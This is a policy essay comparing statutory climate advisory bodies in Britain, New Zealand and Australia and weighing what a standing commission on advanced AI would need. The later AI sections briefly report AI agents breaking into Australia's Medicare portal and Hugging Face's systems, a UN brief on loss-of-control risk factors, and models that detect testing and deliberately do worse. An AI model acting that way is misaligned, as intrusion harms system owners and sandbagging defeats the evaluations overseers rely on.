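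The royal commission was freer than the institute to criticise ministers, because it chose its own subjects and its members had other jobs. But it would have struggled to test an AI model at short notice, and companies might not have trusted part-time outsiders with unreleased systems. Working inside government gives the institute access to those systems and lets it act quickly, but its staff cannot decide for themselves how much of their findings to publish.

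The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave decision-makers measurements, including an estimate that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It was not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The revision created no legal duty to act, because no British law specifies a result at which ministers must respond or a developer must stop.

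## Standing climate commissions in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires British ministers to set a legal limit on greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period. A permanent expert committee reports each year on whether the country is on course, and the government is legally required to respond. Australia set up a weaker version of this model in 2011, and New Zealand adopted much of it in 2019. All three countries' advisory bodies still existed in late 2026, although an Australian government had tried to abolish its country's body and a New Zealand government had decided to narrow the role of its own. In Britain, the Conservatives had promised to repeal the Act, and Reform UK had promised to abandon the Act's targets.

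### How the Climate Change Act works

The House of Commons passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. It set a long-term target of cutting emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019, on the committee's advice, Parliament raised this to 100%, usually called net zero because the country may still emit as much as it removes from the atmosphere. The *Climate Change Act 2008* makes a minister, in practice the energy secretary, responsible for meeting the target. The minister can change the percentage without a new Act, but in most cases only after significant developments in climate science or in international law and policy. The minister must also get the committee's advice, publish reasons for any departure from it and win a vote in both Houses.

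A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a government that must hold an election within five years, so the Act adds carbon budgets. A carbon budget limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years, after subtracting removals and adjusting for any international carbon credits. Ministers must set each budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before it begins. This gives companies time to plan power stations and car factories, but it also means the ministers who set a budget will rarely be in office when it applies.

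The British and devolved governments appoint the members of the Climate Change Committee, which recommends the level of each carbon budget at least six months before ministers have to set it, and publishes its reasons. The committee and the ministers must consider the same list of matters, including climate science, technology, public spending, fuel poverty and industrial competitiveness. If ministers choose a different level, they must publish their reasons. Both Houses of Parliament then have to approve the budget.

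Ministers must also prepare policies that they think will meet the budget, and lay them before Parliament. In most years the committee reports by 30 June on how much progress the country has made and whether it is likely to meet its budgets and the 2050 target. The government must respond by 15 October, though it can extend that deadline by order. About a year and a half after a budget period ends, ministers publish a final statement of emissions. If the country has exceeded the budget, they must explain why and set out how they will make up for it later, but nobody is fined.

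Ministers cannot revoke a budget once the deadline for setting it has passed, and they can amend it only if circumstances have changed significantly. Under Part 2 of the Act, ministers can direct how the committee works, but not what it advises. They also decide how much money it gets. The committee can gather information and commission research, but this part of the Act gives it no power to compel evidence. It needs that power less than a body studying private AI laboratories would, because ministers must publish national emissions figures every year.

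### From advice to law: the seventh budget

The seventh carbon budget covers 2038 to 2042. In February 2025 the committee recommended a limit equivalent to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, including the UK's share of international aviation and shipping. This averages 107 million tonnes a year, roughly 87% below the 1990 level. The country emitted 407 million tonnes in 2025, about half the 1990 level.

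Ministers invited the Commons Environmental Audit Committee to examine the advice. The committee supported the recommended level but warned that people might not consent to net zero if they had to pay early and unevenly for later benefits, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. Miliband (2026), then energy secretary, accepted the 535 million tonnes in a written statement on 2 June. He published an impact assessment with the draft order and said a plan for meeting the budget would follow once Parliament had approved it.

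| Step | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Committee publishes its advice | February 2025 |
| Environmental Audit Committee opens its inquiry | September 2025 |
| Environmental Audit Committee reports | March 2026 |
| Ministers lay the draft order before Parliament | 2 June 2026 |
| Lords vote | 23 June 2026 |
| Commons vote | 24 June 2026 |
| Legal deadline | 30 June 2026 |
| Budget period begins | January 2038 |

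In the Lords, Conservatives proposed an amendment regretting that the order would raise energy prices, speed up deindustrialisation and require people to eat less meat and dairy. The amendment, which expressed disapproval without blocking the order, passed by 61 votes to 60, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Lord Deben, who had chaired the Climate Change Committee for more than a decade, was the only Conservative to vote against the amendment.

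The Commons approved the budget by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that every Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Plaid Cymru and Scottish National MP who voted supported it, while all 85 Conservative and six Reform UK MPs who voted opposed it. The Conservatives had supported the Act in 2008.

The budget became law 16 months after the advice and eleven and a half years before it starts. This timetable suits power stations, which take years to build and then run for decades.

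### Evidence that the committee matters

British governments have set every carbon budget so far at the level the committee recommended. The fourth budget suggests that the committee doesn't only propose what ministers already want. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department objected that the proposed limit for 2023 to 2027 would hurt industry. After an argument in cabinet, David Cameron's government accepted the limit on condition that it be reviewed in 2014, and left it unchanged after the review. The limit probably survived partly because ministers who opposed it would have had to explain in public why they knew better than the committee.

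Politicians outside government use the committee's work too. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examines the committee's role in parliamentary debate. It found that most politicians supported the committee and used its analysis to hold the government to account and to argue for stronger policy. It found little sign that the committee merely helped ministers to justify decisions they had already made. The paper describes the committee mainly as a "knowledge broker", a source of information that politicians trust, and sometimes as an advocate for particular policies.

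Sam Fankhauser, one of the three researchers, had been a member of the committee, which may have biased their judgement. The study also covers the committee's first ten years, when the main parties agreed on the Act. An adviser can stay out of party politics more easily when the parties agree, and the votes of June 2026 suggest that this agreement has ended.

The committee's influence on particular policies is harder to measure. Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, in *Advising national climate policy makers*, analysed all 700 recommendations that the committee made between 2009 and 2020. In a later study of the same years, *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) examined the government's written replies and treated acceptance as a sign of influence. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), a briefing based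 on this research, reports that repeating a recommendation makes acceptance more likely. A temporary inquiry cannot repeat its recommendations in this way. However, the link may arise partly because the committee is more inclined to repeat advice that it thinks ministers are close to taking.

In its reply to the committee's 2023 report, the government wrote that it was "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the priority recommendations. The committee had just found credible plans for only 25% of the emissions cuts the government was legally bound to make. edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* noted that most of the actions in the reply were existing commitments. Because of its duty to respond, the government did answer each point, as the energy department, DESNZ (2025), did again two years later. Anyone can compare these answers with the committee's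 next report. The National Audit Office could not make such a comparison for half of the public inquiries whose recommendations it tried to follow up.

### Why ministers accept targets and neglect measures

On 24 June 2026, the day the Commons approved the seventh budget, the committee told Parliament that the government was "not moving fast enough" to cut emissions. Britain has nonetheless met its first three carbon budgets and will almost certainly meet the fourth, according to the committee's report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (Climate Change Committee, 2026). The fourth budget allows 1,950 million tonnes, and Britain emitted 1,124 million in the first three years, leaving an average of 413 million for each of the last two. In 2025 it emitted about 367 million tonnes, not counting international flights and shipping, which the budget excludes. The committee also found credible plans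 for the whole of the fifth budget.

But ministers set the fourth and fifth budgets in 2011 and 2016, when the target for 2050 was still an 80% cut. Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019 without tightening those budgets, so the country could meet both and still fall behind on net zero. Setting limits so far ahead makes them predictable but can leave some of them out of date. The committee therefore also measures progress against Britain's separate promise under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. The government's plan would cut them by 65%, or by 60% counting only the policies that the committee considers credible or exposed to limited risk.

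| State of the plans | Share of cuts needed by 2030 | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible | 44% | Much of the growth in renewable power and electric cars |
| Some risks | 15% | Cleaner lorries, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | 19% | Low-carbon heating in homes beyond existing grants |
| Insufficient | 4% | Heating in public and commercial buildings |
| No plan | 17% | |

The committee scored the government's response to each of its earlier recommendations. It found good progress on expanding low-carbon electricity but none on a comprehensive programme for public buildings, where ministers were ending the existing scheme. Heat pump installations in existing homes rose by only 7% in 2025, after growing by 56% the year before.

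Much of the explanation is political. A minister can accept a carbon budget for 2038 with one order and one vote, and most of the burden will fall on other ministers, but making people replace their gas boilers would annoy voters immediately. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and said he was keeping the net zero target. He could do both because the target had no consequences for him that year, while the ban was already affecting car makers' plans.

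The law also gives the committee's advice on the budget more weight than its advice on measures. A minister who departs from the recommended budget must publish reasons and defend a different number in Parliament. On measures, the minister only has to respond to the committee's points, and can do so by saying they are under review. Responsibility is also divided, because the energy secretary answers for the budget but the Treasury decides how to tax electricity and other departments deal with airports and farms. The committee thinks Britain needs fewer cattle and sheep, for example, but the government's plan does not address livestock numbers.

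Ministers are entitled to choose how to meet a target they have accepted. Whether to make driving more expensive or reduce flying is a political question, and a committee of experts has no special claim to answer it. But a minister who rejects one measure needs another that cuts emissions by as much, and the government hasn't found enough measures to meet its 2030 target.

Researchers at the London School of Economics warned that a government that ignored the committee's advice on measures could face a legal challenge, according to IEMA's *UK government warned of legal action for ignoring climate watchdog*. Campaigners later took the government to court, and in July 2022 the High Court ruled that its net zero strategy broke the Act. Officials had not told the minister who approved the strategy that the policies they could quantify would deliver only about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth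 budget. The court found the replacement plan unlawful in May 2024, and a new government published a third plan in October 2025. The judges enforced the Act's duty to have a proper plan, but they did not order ministers to follow the committee's advice.

### New Zealand's commission and its critics in court

New Zealand's Parliament passed its own version, known as the Zero Carbon Act, in November 2019, with the support of the opposition National Party. The Act set a target of net zero by 2050 for all greenhouse gases except biogenic methane, which comes from farming and waste and had to fall by 24 to 47% from its 2017 level. The separate target was a concession to a country that depends heavily on cattle and sheep farming.

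The law also created emissions budgets and a Climate Change Commission. According to its *Our role*, the commission advises the government and monitors progress but doesn't write policy or set targets. Originally, it also advised ministers on the direction of their policies before they wrote each five-yearly emissions reduction plan, a stage at which the British Act does not require advice on measures.

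The commission published a draft of its first advice in early 2021, received more than 15,000 submissions and delivered the final version that May. It recommended emissions budgets of 290 million tonnes for 2022 to 2025, 312 million for 2026 to 2030 and 253 million for 2031 to 2035. A year later ministers adopted the first figure and set the other two slightly lower, at 305 and 240 million.

By then the group Lawyers for Climate Action had taken the commission to court for being too lenient. The group argued that the commission had made a weak target look strong by comparing New Zealand's gross emissions in 2010, which leave out the carbon that forests absorb, with its net emissions in 2030, which subtract it. It also argued that the law required the commission to recommend budgets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The High Court dismissed the case in November 2022, and the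 Court of Appeal did so in 2025. The judges treated the commission's methods largely as matters of expert judgement, and 1.5°C as an aim of the law rather than a strict limit on each budget.

The outcome keeps judges from rewriting advisers' calculations. It also means that an expert body's choice of method can decide how strict a target is. Ministers and Parliament can overturn that choice if they understand what the method does, but others outside the body have little chance of doing so.

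### A narrower role from 2025

A National-led coalition took office in late 2023. The commission then advised it to strengthen the existing target so that by 2050 New Zealand would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it emitted. The commission argued that the effects of climate change were arriving sooner and were more severe than expected in 2019, and that faster emissions cuts were compatible with economic growth (RNZ, 2025). The government rejected the advice in November 2025.

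The government also sought other advice on methane. In 2024 it asked a separate scientific panel how far methane would have to fall to cause no additional warming beyond its 2017 level. The panel answered 14 to 24%, and in October 2025 ministers adopted that range as the new target for 2050 instead of the 35 to 47% the commission had recommended. The panel answered competently, but the government's question was based on a political choice that New Zealand's farmers need not reduce the warming they already cause. Even when a statute guarantees a commission's right to give advice, ministers can still ask another body a different question.

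According to 1News' *Govt considers sidelining Climate Change Commission from emissions advice* (2025), the climate minister, Simon Watts, repeatedly denied in September 2025 that he planned to end the commission's role in advising on emissions reduction plans. Two days later his office confirmed that the government was considering it. In November Watts announced that the role would end. The Spinoff reported that ministers would also be able to amend or replace a plan at any time without consulting the public, and that the commission would review progress on adapting to climate change once during each five-year plan instead of three times.

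Watts called parts of the existing system "unnecessarily complex and duplicative". The criticism has some merit, because the commission advised on each plan beforehand and assessed it afterwards. But the commission had recently found the government's plan "wholly inadequate", and Robert McLachlan, a mathematician at Massey University, told RNZ that ministers seemed to be removing its role because they disliked what it said. The timing makes his suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

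Lawyers for Climate Action, which had sued the commission, defended its role. In *Changes announced to the Climate Change Response Act 2002*, the group complained that the government was reducing expert and public input into important decisions. A piece published by the University of Waikato compares the 2019 law with the rules on elections and public finance, which shape decisions without dictating them, and warns against reducing the commission to a "mere technical system monitor".

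Ministers planned to make the changes through a bill in 2026, according to TheLawyerMag's *Government to amend emissions trading scheme settings, other climate change requirements*. The changes, like the gene technology reform, now depend partly on the coalition talks that followed the November election. New Zealand's Parliament has one chamber, and a majority there can reshape the commission with a single law.

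### Australia's Authority survives abolition

Australia's experience is close to an experiment on the value of a statute, because in 2013 it had two climate bodies and only one of them, the Climate Change Authority, was created by statute. The other, the Climate Commission, informed the public about climate change under the scientist Tim Flannery. Parliament created the Authority in 2011, as part of a Labor government's carbon pricing laws, to advise on emissions targets and carbon pricing. It began work in July 2012, and its first chair was Bernie Fraser, a former governor of the central bank.

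Tony Abbott won the election of September 2013 on a promise to abolish the carbon price. His government closed the Climate Commission the day after he took office. Its members refounded it as a charity, the Climate Council, and raised about a million dollars from the public within days. Abbott needed a law to close the Authority. The House of Representatives passed his bill, but the Senate rejected it in March 2014. The government tried again after new senators took their seats in July. Clive Palmer, a mining magnate whose party held crucial Senate votes, helped Abbott repeal the carbon price but refused to let him abolish the Authority.

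The Authority continued to exist in law but lost most of its influence. In early 2014 it recommended that Australia cut emissions by 19% from their 2000 level by 2020, but the government kept a target of 5%. The Authority's staff fell from more than 30 to around ten. Fraser resigned in 2015, and the government then filled vacant seats with members of its own choosing. In 2016 two of the remaining original members, Clive Hamilton and David Karoly, dissented from a report they thought had been shaped to suit the government's politics. They argued that the report ignored how little Australia could still emit if the world was to limit warming.

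An adviser in this condition may be worse than none, because a government can point to it as proof that it takes advice. But the Authority still existed, so the next Labor government could build on it. That government took office in May 2022 and in September passed a Climate Change Act, which set targets of cutting emissions to 43% below 2005 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. The minister must now report to parliament on progress every year, after receiving the Authority's advice, and explain any decision to reject that advice. The government also gave the Authority more money and staff.

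In 2024 the Labor government appointed Matt Kean, a former Liberal treasurer of New South Wales, as chair of the Climate Change Authority. In September 2025 the Authority recommended cutting emissions by 62 to 70% by 2035, and ministers adopted that range. Any agreement between the parties ended two months later, when the Liberal Party dropped its own commitment to net zero.

| | UK Climate Change Committee | New Zealand Climate Change Commission | Australian Climate Change Authority |
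| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created by | Climate Change Act 2008 | Zero Carbon Act 2019 | Its own act of 2011 |
| Advises on | Targets, five-year budgets and measures | Targets, five-year budgets and, until the planned change, the direction of plans | Targets and climate policies |
| What ministers must do | Reply every year, and give reasons for setting a different budget | Respond to its reports, and give reasons for setting a different budget | Since 2022, report yearly and give reasons for rejecting its advice |
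| Treatment by opponents | Opposition pledge to repeal the Act | Narrower role announced in 2025 | Failed abolition, then reduced staff |
| In late 2026 | Operating | Operating | Operating, with a larger role than before 2022 |

The Authority survived because Abbott did not control the Senate, which Australians elect separately and by proportional representation. A British government with a Commons majority would face a much weaker obstacle, because the Lords can only delay most bills by about a year and by convention do not vote down bills that carry out the winning party's manifesto promises.

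### The pledge to repeal the British Act

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the Climate Change Act if it won the next election. In *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, Ward (2025), at the London School of Economics' Grantham Research Institute, disputed her claims. Reform UK wants to go at least as far. Its deputy leader, Richard Tice, promised in February 2026 to abolish the energy department and said net zero would be "for the dustbin" (Paul, *Reform 'will scrap net zero department' if it wins next election*).

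UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) shows that the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repealing the Act on 2 September 2026, under a procedure that gives backbenchers ten minutes to argue for a bill. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes repeal, reports in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the motion would also have called for abolishing the committee, and that the Conservatives dropped the plan the night before. They may have dropped it only because Bowie had just become their energy spokesman and the procedure is meant for backbenchers. His promotion hardly suggests that they had changed their minds about the Act.

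The UK's Climate Change Act was still in force at the end of 2026, and MPs were still complaining that ministers did too little with the Climate Change Committee's advice. In November, the Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee criticised failures to act on that advice, especially on preparing the country for a hotter climate. It asked for a national electrification strategy to close the gap for 2030.

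Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. If a party hostile to net zero won and left the Act in place, its government would have to set the eighth carbon budget, for 2043 to 2047, by the end of June 2031. It could choose a looser limit than the committee advised, but it would have to publish its reasons, and campaigners could ask a court whether the limit was consistent with the 2050 target. Both opposition parties seem to have recognised that repealing the Act would be a simpler way to abandon net zero.

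### Binding ministers without binding Parliament

Supporters of climate commissions say these bodies commit a country to a policy for longer than one government lasts. Nigel Topping, who chairs the Climate Change Committee, welcomed the seventh budget in *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* as a source of "long-term certainty" for businesses and investors. The British record supports a modest version of this claim. The Act has outlasted changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024, and governments that weakened particular policies kept the budgets. A minister who wants to relax a target must obtain advice, give reasons and win a vote, and no minister has yet tried.

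But the Climate Change Act can't bind Parliament, so an investor who builds a factory in 2027 because of a carbon budget for 2038 is also betting on the outcome of the next two or three elections. The Act probably lasted as much because the main parties agreed with it as because of its design. Now that they disagree, it will slow down a government that wants to abandon the policy and force it to do so openly. This still offers some protection, because a government can't repeal the Act as quietly as it can let a heat pump grant expire.

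Critics on the other side object to the same feature because they think unelected experts should not have so much say over how people heat their homes and what they eat. Annabel Denham of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, complained in the institute's *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) that the committee's scope had expanded enormously and that it was "acting like an eco-activist NGO". The Act exposes the committee to some of this criticism by requiring it to consider fuel poverty, taxation and the competitiveness of industry, which nobody can weigh against each other by scientific expertise alone.

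The usual reply is that Parliament keeps the vote, but a right to vote gives experts' advice little democratic authority if MPs hardly use it. Smeeton, whose think tank supports net zero, makes the usual case in *Analysis*, pointing out that ministers can set a budget above or below the recommended level and that either House can reject it. He also mentions that the sixth carbon budget did not get a full Commons debate in 2021, because a small committee of MPs dealt with it. Two years earlier, the Commons had approved the net zero target itself after a debate of about 90 minutes, without a recorded vote.

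The seventh budget went better. The Environmental Audit Committee asked ministers not to send the order to a small committee, and they agreed, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). MPs who opposed the budget could then say so in the chamber and vote against it. But MPs cannot amend an order of this kind, so they still had to accept or reject a single number, and they had to do so before the government had published its plan for meeting the budget. Miliband defended that sequence on the grounds that good policies take time to prepare, but it means MPs must approve a limit before they know who will pay for it.

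Ministers could answer much of the objection while keeping expert advice by publishing two or three outline plans with each proposed budget, including the likely costs for different households. They could build on the impact assessment they already publish.

The critics overestimate the committee's power. Ministers have followed its advice on every carbon budget, but they have often ignored it on heating, livestock and airports. For example, the government ended its main scheme for replacing boilers in schools and hospitals, which the committee would not have done.

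## What an AI version of a climate commission would need

Britain's Climate Change Committee can report each June whether ministers are on course because Parliament gave it a number to measure their progress against. It also has a long-term target, a fixed calendar, public data and a science that most governments no longer dispute. A commission on advanced AI would have to rely on substitutes for all five, and although some are usable, none works as well as the original.

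### No tonne of AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever its source, so a government can add up its country's emissions and compare one year with the next. AI has no equivalent unit. The closest is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, and the EU bases its threshold for the riskiest models on it.

But compute is only an input, and a commission that tracked nothing else could have missed most of the gains of 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that these gains came largely without bigger training runs. They cite a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August.

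Test scores come closer to measuring ability, but a test becomes less useful as AI systems approach the top score. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives examples of how quickly scores can rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A target based on a test score might therefore need a new test within two years, whereas Britain can measure its emissions against 1990 for sixty years.

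A commission could count harm instead. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep databases of AI incidents, but a count depends on who is looking for them. Apparently not even OpenAI knew for nearly eight weeks that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, so any count that July would have missed the incident. If every developer started monitoring its agents properly, the number of known incidents would probably go up even if the agents were behaving better.

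Emissions are also a by-product that nearly everyone wants to get rid of, but an AI model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and those who attack it. Most governments want AI to be more capable and less dangerous, but no unit of danger exists in which they could set a target.

### Rules that start with "if"

Net zero by 2050 is a target with a deadline. For AI, a conditional rule looks more workable, under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Leading developers already have rules like this and have begun to hold back models that cross their thresholds. But as the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out, they set the thresholds themselves, with no standard tests and no outside verification. A parliament could set the thresholds and have a commission report when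 a model crosses one.

In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that asks states to explore an international institution that could convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

The weak point is deciding where to set each threshold. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to make a biological weapon, but the UN panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. A threshold for biological risk would therefore be partly a guess. If it is too low, ministers will learn to ignore the commission's alarms, and if it is too high, the alarm will come too late.

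### A calendar that keeps slipping

British ministers must set a carbon budget more than eleven years before it begins. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure in one annual report would be three to eight times too low when the next came out.

Fixed reporting dates are still worth having, because they stop ministers from quietly dropping the subject. But a commission on AI would also need to be able to report between those dates when something important happens.

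### Other people's data and other people's models

The British government publishes the country's emissions every year, whether the figures are good or bad. The AI equivalent would be the results of model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. But companies largely design the methods for judging their own models' safety, and the UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and could then deliberately do worse.

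A law can improve the supply of information from developers. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained powers to investigate developers of general-purpose models. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies risk fines if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A national commission would have no automatic right to see those answers.

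Even with better data, an AI commission in most countries could judge only how well its government had prepared. Britain's energy secretary can fairly be held responsible for Britain's emissions, but no British minister controls how fast a Californian company's models improve.

### How settled the science is

Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide causes warming, but still disagree about how much warming a given amount will cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gathers their findings for governments, had been publishing reports for 18 years when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act.

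Experts on AI disagree about much more basic things. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), says they disagree about whether losing control of AI could plausibly lead to human extinction. The UN panel cannot yet reach confident conclusions on several subjects, including AI's effects on jobs and whether existing rules on AI make any difference. The uncertainty about rules is a bigger problem for a commission whose work would be to recommend them.

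A commission can work under these conditions if it publishes the disagreement along with its advice. But it can't tell ministers that the science requires a particular number, and a large part of the climate committees' authority has come from being able to do that.

### Three bodies to borrow from

Few countries could afford to assemble all this evidence themselves, and since 2025 they have not entirely had to.

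The oldest source is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The British government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report depends a good deal on one country's goodwill.

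The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, but by October its writers thought a yearly report was too slow. They published a short "Key Update" on capabilities that month and another on safeguards and risk management in November. These updates are probably the most useful part for a national commission to copy, because they are quick and the same people write them to much the same standard. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the international report makes no specific policy recommendations, which leaves that work to national advisers.

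In 2023, Eric Schmidt and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed an AI body modelled on the IPCC, according to Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*, and UN advisers made a similar proposal a year later. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). The members, who serve for three years, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plan a full one in 2027. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, so a commission concerned with those would need other sources.

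The panel can also publish briefs between its annual reports. The first, on 21 September, covered the OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It appeared about two months after the incident became public, which is fast for a UN body. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or treat its uncertainty as a sign of safety.

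The EU's scientific panel is the only one of the three whose findings can lead to legal action. Its 60 members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's riskiest category. At least half of them plus one must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, test the model itself, require the developer to act or close the alert. With the backing of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out these rules.

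Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the European Commission was counting on the panel's alerts to cover the year before the AI Office's full powers began. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself.

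| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Over 100 contributing experts | 40 | 60 |
| Who chooses them | Governments and three international bodies nominate the advisers | General Assembly | European Commission |
| Reporting | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects | Whenever it has advice or an alert |
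| Powers | None | None | Alerts, and requests for information through the Commission |

Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, chairs the first of these sources, co-chairs the second and sits on the third. If all three agree about a danger, a national commission should therefore not count that as three independent opinions. The US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, has not committed itself to the findings. It voted against the UN panel and is not among the countries that Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list as nominating advisers to the safety report, though individual Americans take part in the UN and EU panels.

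### What people have proposed

The idea of a permanent national body for AI dates back to at least 2016, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for a standing commission, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London, to study AI's social, ethical and legal effects. Out-Law quotes the MPs admitting that they could not yet foresee how the change brought by AI would unfold, which is a decent argument for a body that can keep returning to the subject.

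Ministers created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead, and said they intended to establish it in law. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, urged them to do so and to have the centre help regulators deal with AI (Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*). The centre never got its statute, and ministers disbanded its advisory board in 2023 and renamed what was left in 2024. Britain has therefore already had a standing adviser on AI without legal protection, and it lasted about as long as New Zealand's Bioethics Council.

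More recent proposals go beyond advice. Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, wanted a single independent national AI centre. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making the AI Security Institute a regulator with authority over models above certain levels of compute and general ability. It argues that the industry is unregulated and that companies' promises are voluntary.

One objection to all such bodies is that the industry would capture them. The EU bars serving members of its panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and it publishes their declarations of interest. People can still join the panel straight from an AI company, and perhaps they should be able to, since former employees gave British MPs some of their best evidence. Dependence on companies for access is harder to regulate. METR, which the European Commission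 has hired to help spot signs that AI is escaping human control, has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and could not do much of its work without them. That dependence doesn't always prevent criticism, since METR has criticised Anthropic's risk report.

Others object that a new body would duplicate existing ones. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reports that the standards committee concluded Britain did not need a new AI regulator and that existing regulators should adapt. But the committee was looking at AI in public services. It was not looking at whether the country is ready for the next generation of models, which no sector regulator is responsible for judging. In Britain, a new body would overlap mainly with the AI Security Institute. The two could divide the work as Britain does on climate, where government statisticians measure emissions and the Climate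 Change Committee judges whether ministers are doing enough about them.

National quotas are a smaller worry, though a real one for any body that has to represent regions or parties. Member states insisted on at least one expert from each country where a suitable candidate applied. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small country had someone who understood frontier models well enough, and wanted specialists who had tested them from outside the companies. The final list includes some, such as Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI.

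The objection that AI policy lacks a measurable goal has the least satisfactory answer. A commission could measure things that ministers control, such as the share of new frontier models that a public body tested before release, or the hours between an incident and a warning to hospitals. Ministers would find these figures hard to dispute. But a government could score well on all of them while the models became more dangerous. Carbon budgets avoid this problem because they limit emissions directly.

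### A hypothetical commission and a sudden jump

The last objection, slowness, is easiest to judge with an example. Everything about the following commission is invented.

A hypothetical country with no frontier developers passes an AI Commission Act. The commission's nine experts report to parliament every March. Parliament also approves a short list of capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the commission can issue urgent advice at any time, and ministers must reply in writing, with reasons, within 30 days. One threshold is crossed when an AI agent breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, without help, in at least half of its attempts. The best model so far has succeeded in 15%. The commission has no laboratory, but a friendly country's testing institute has agreed to share its results.

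| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A developer abroad finishes training a model and starts using it internally |
| 21 | The developer gives the testing institute access |
| 28 | The institute measures a success rate of 70% and tells the commission |
| 31 | The commission votes and sends ministers urgent advice |
| 42 | The developer releases the model to the public |
| 61 | Ministers must reply by this day |
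| About 300 | A new law takes effect, if parliament is as quick as the EU was with its 2026 amendments |

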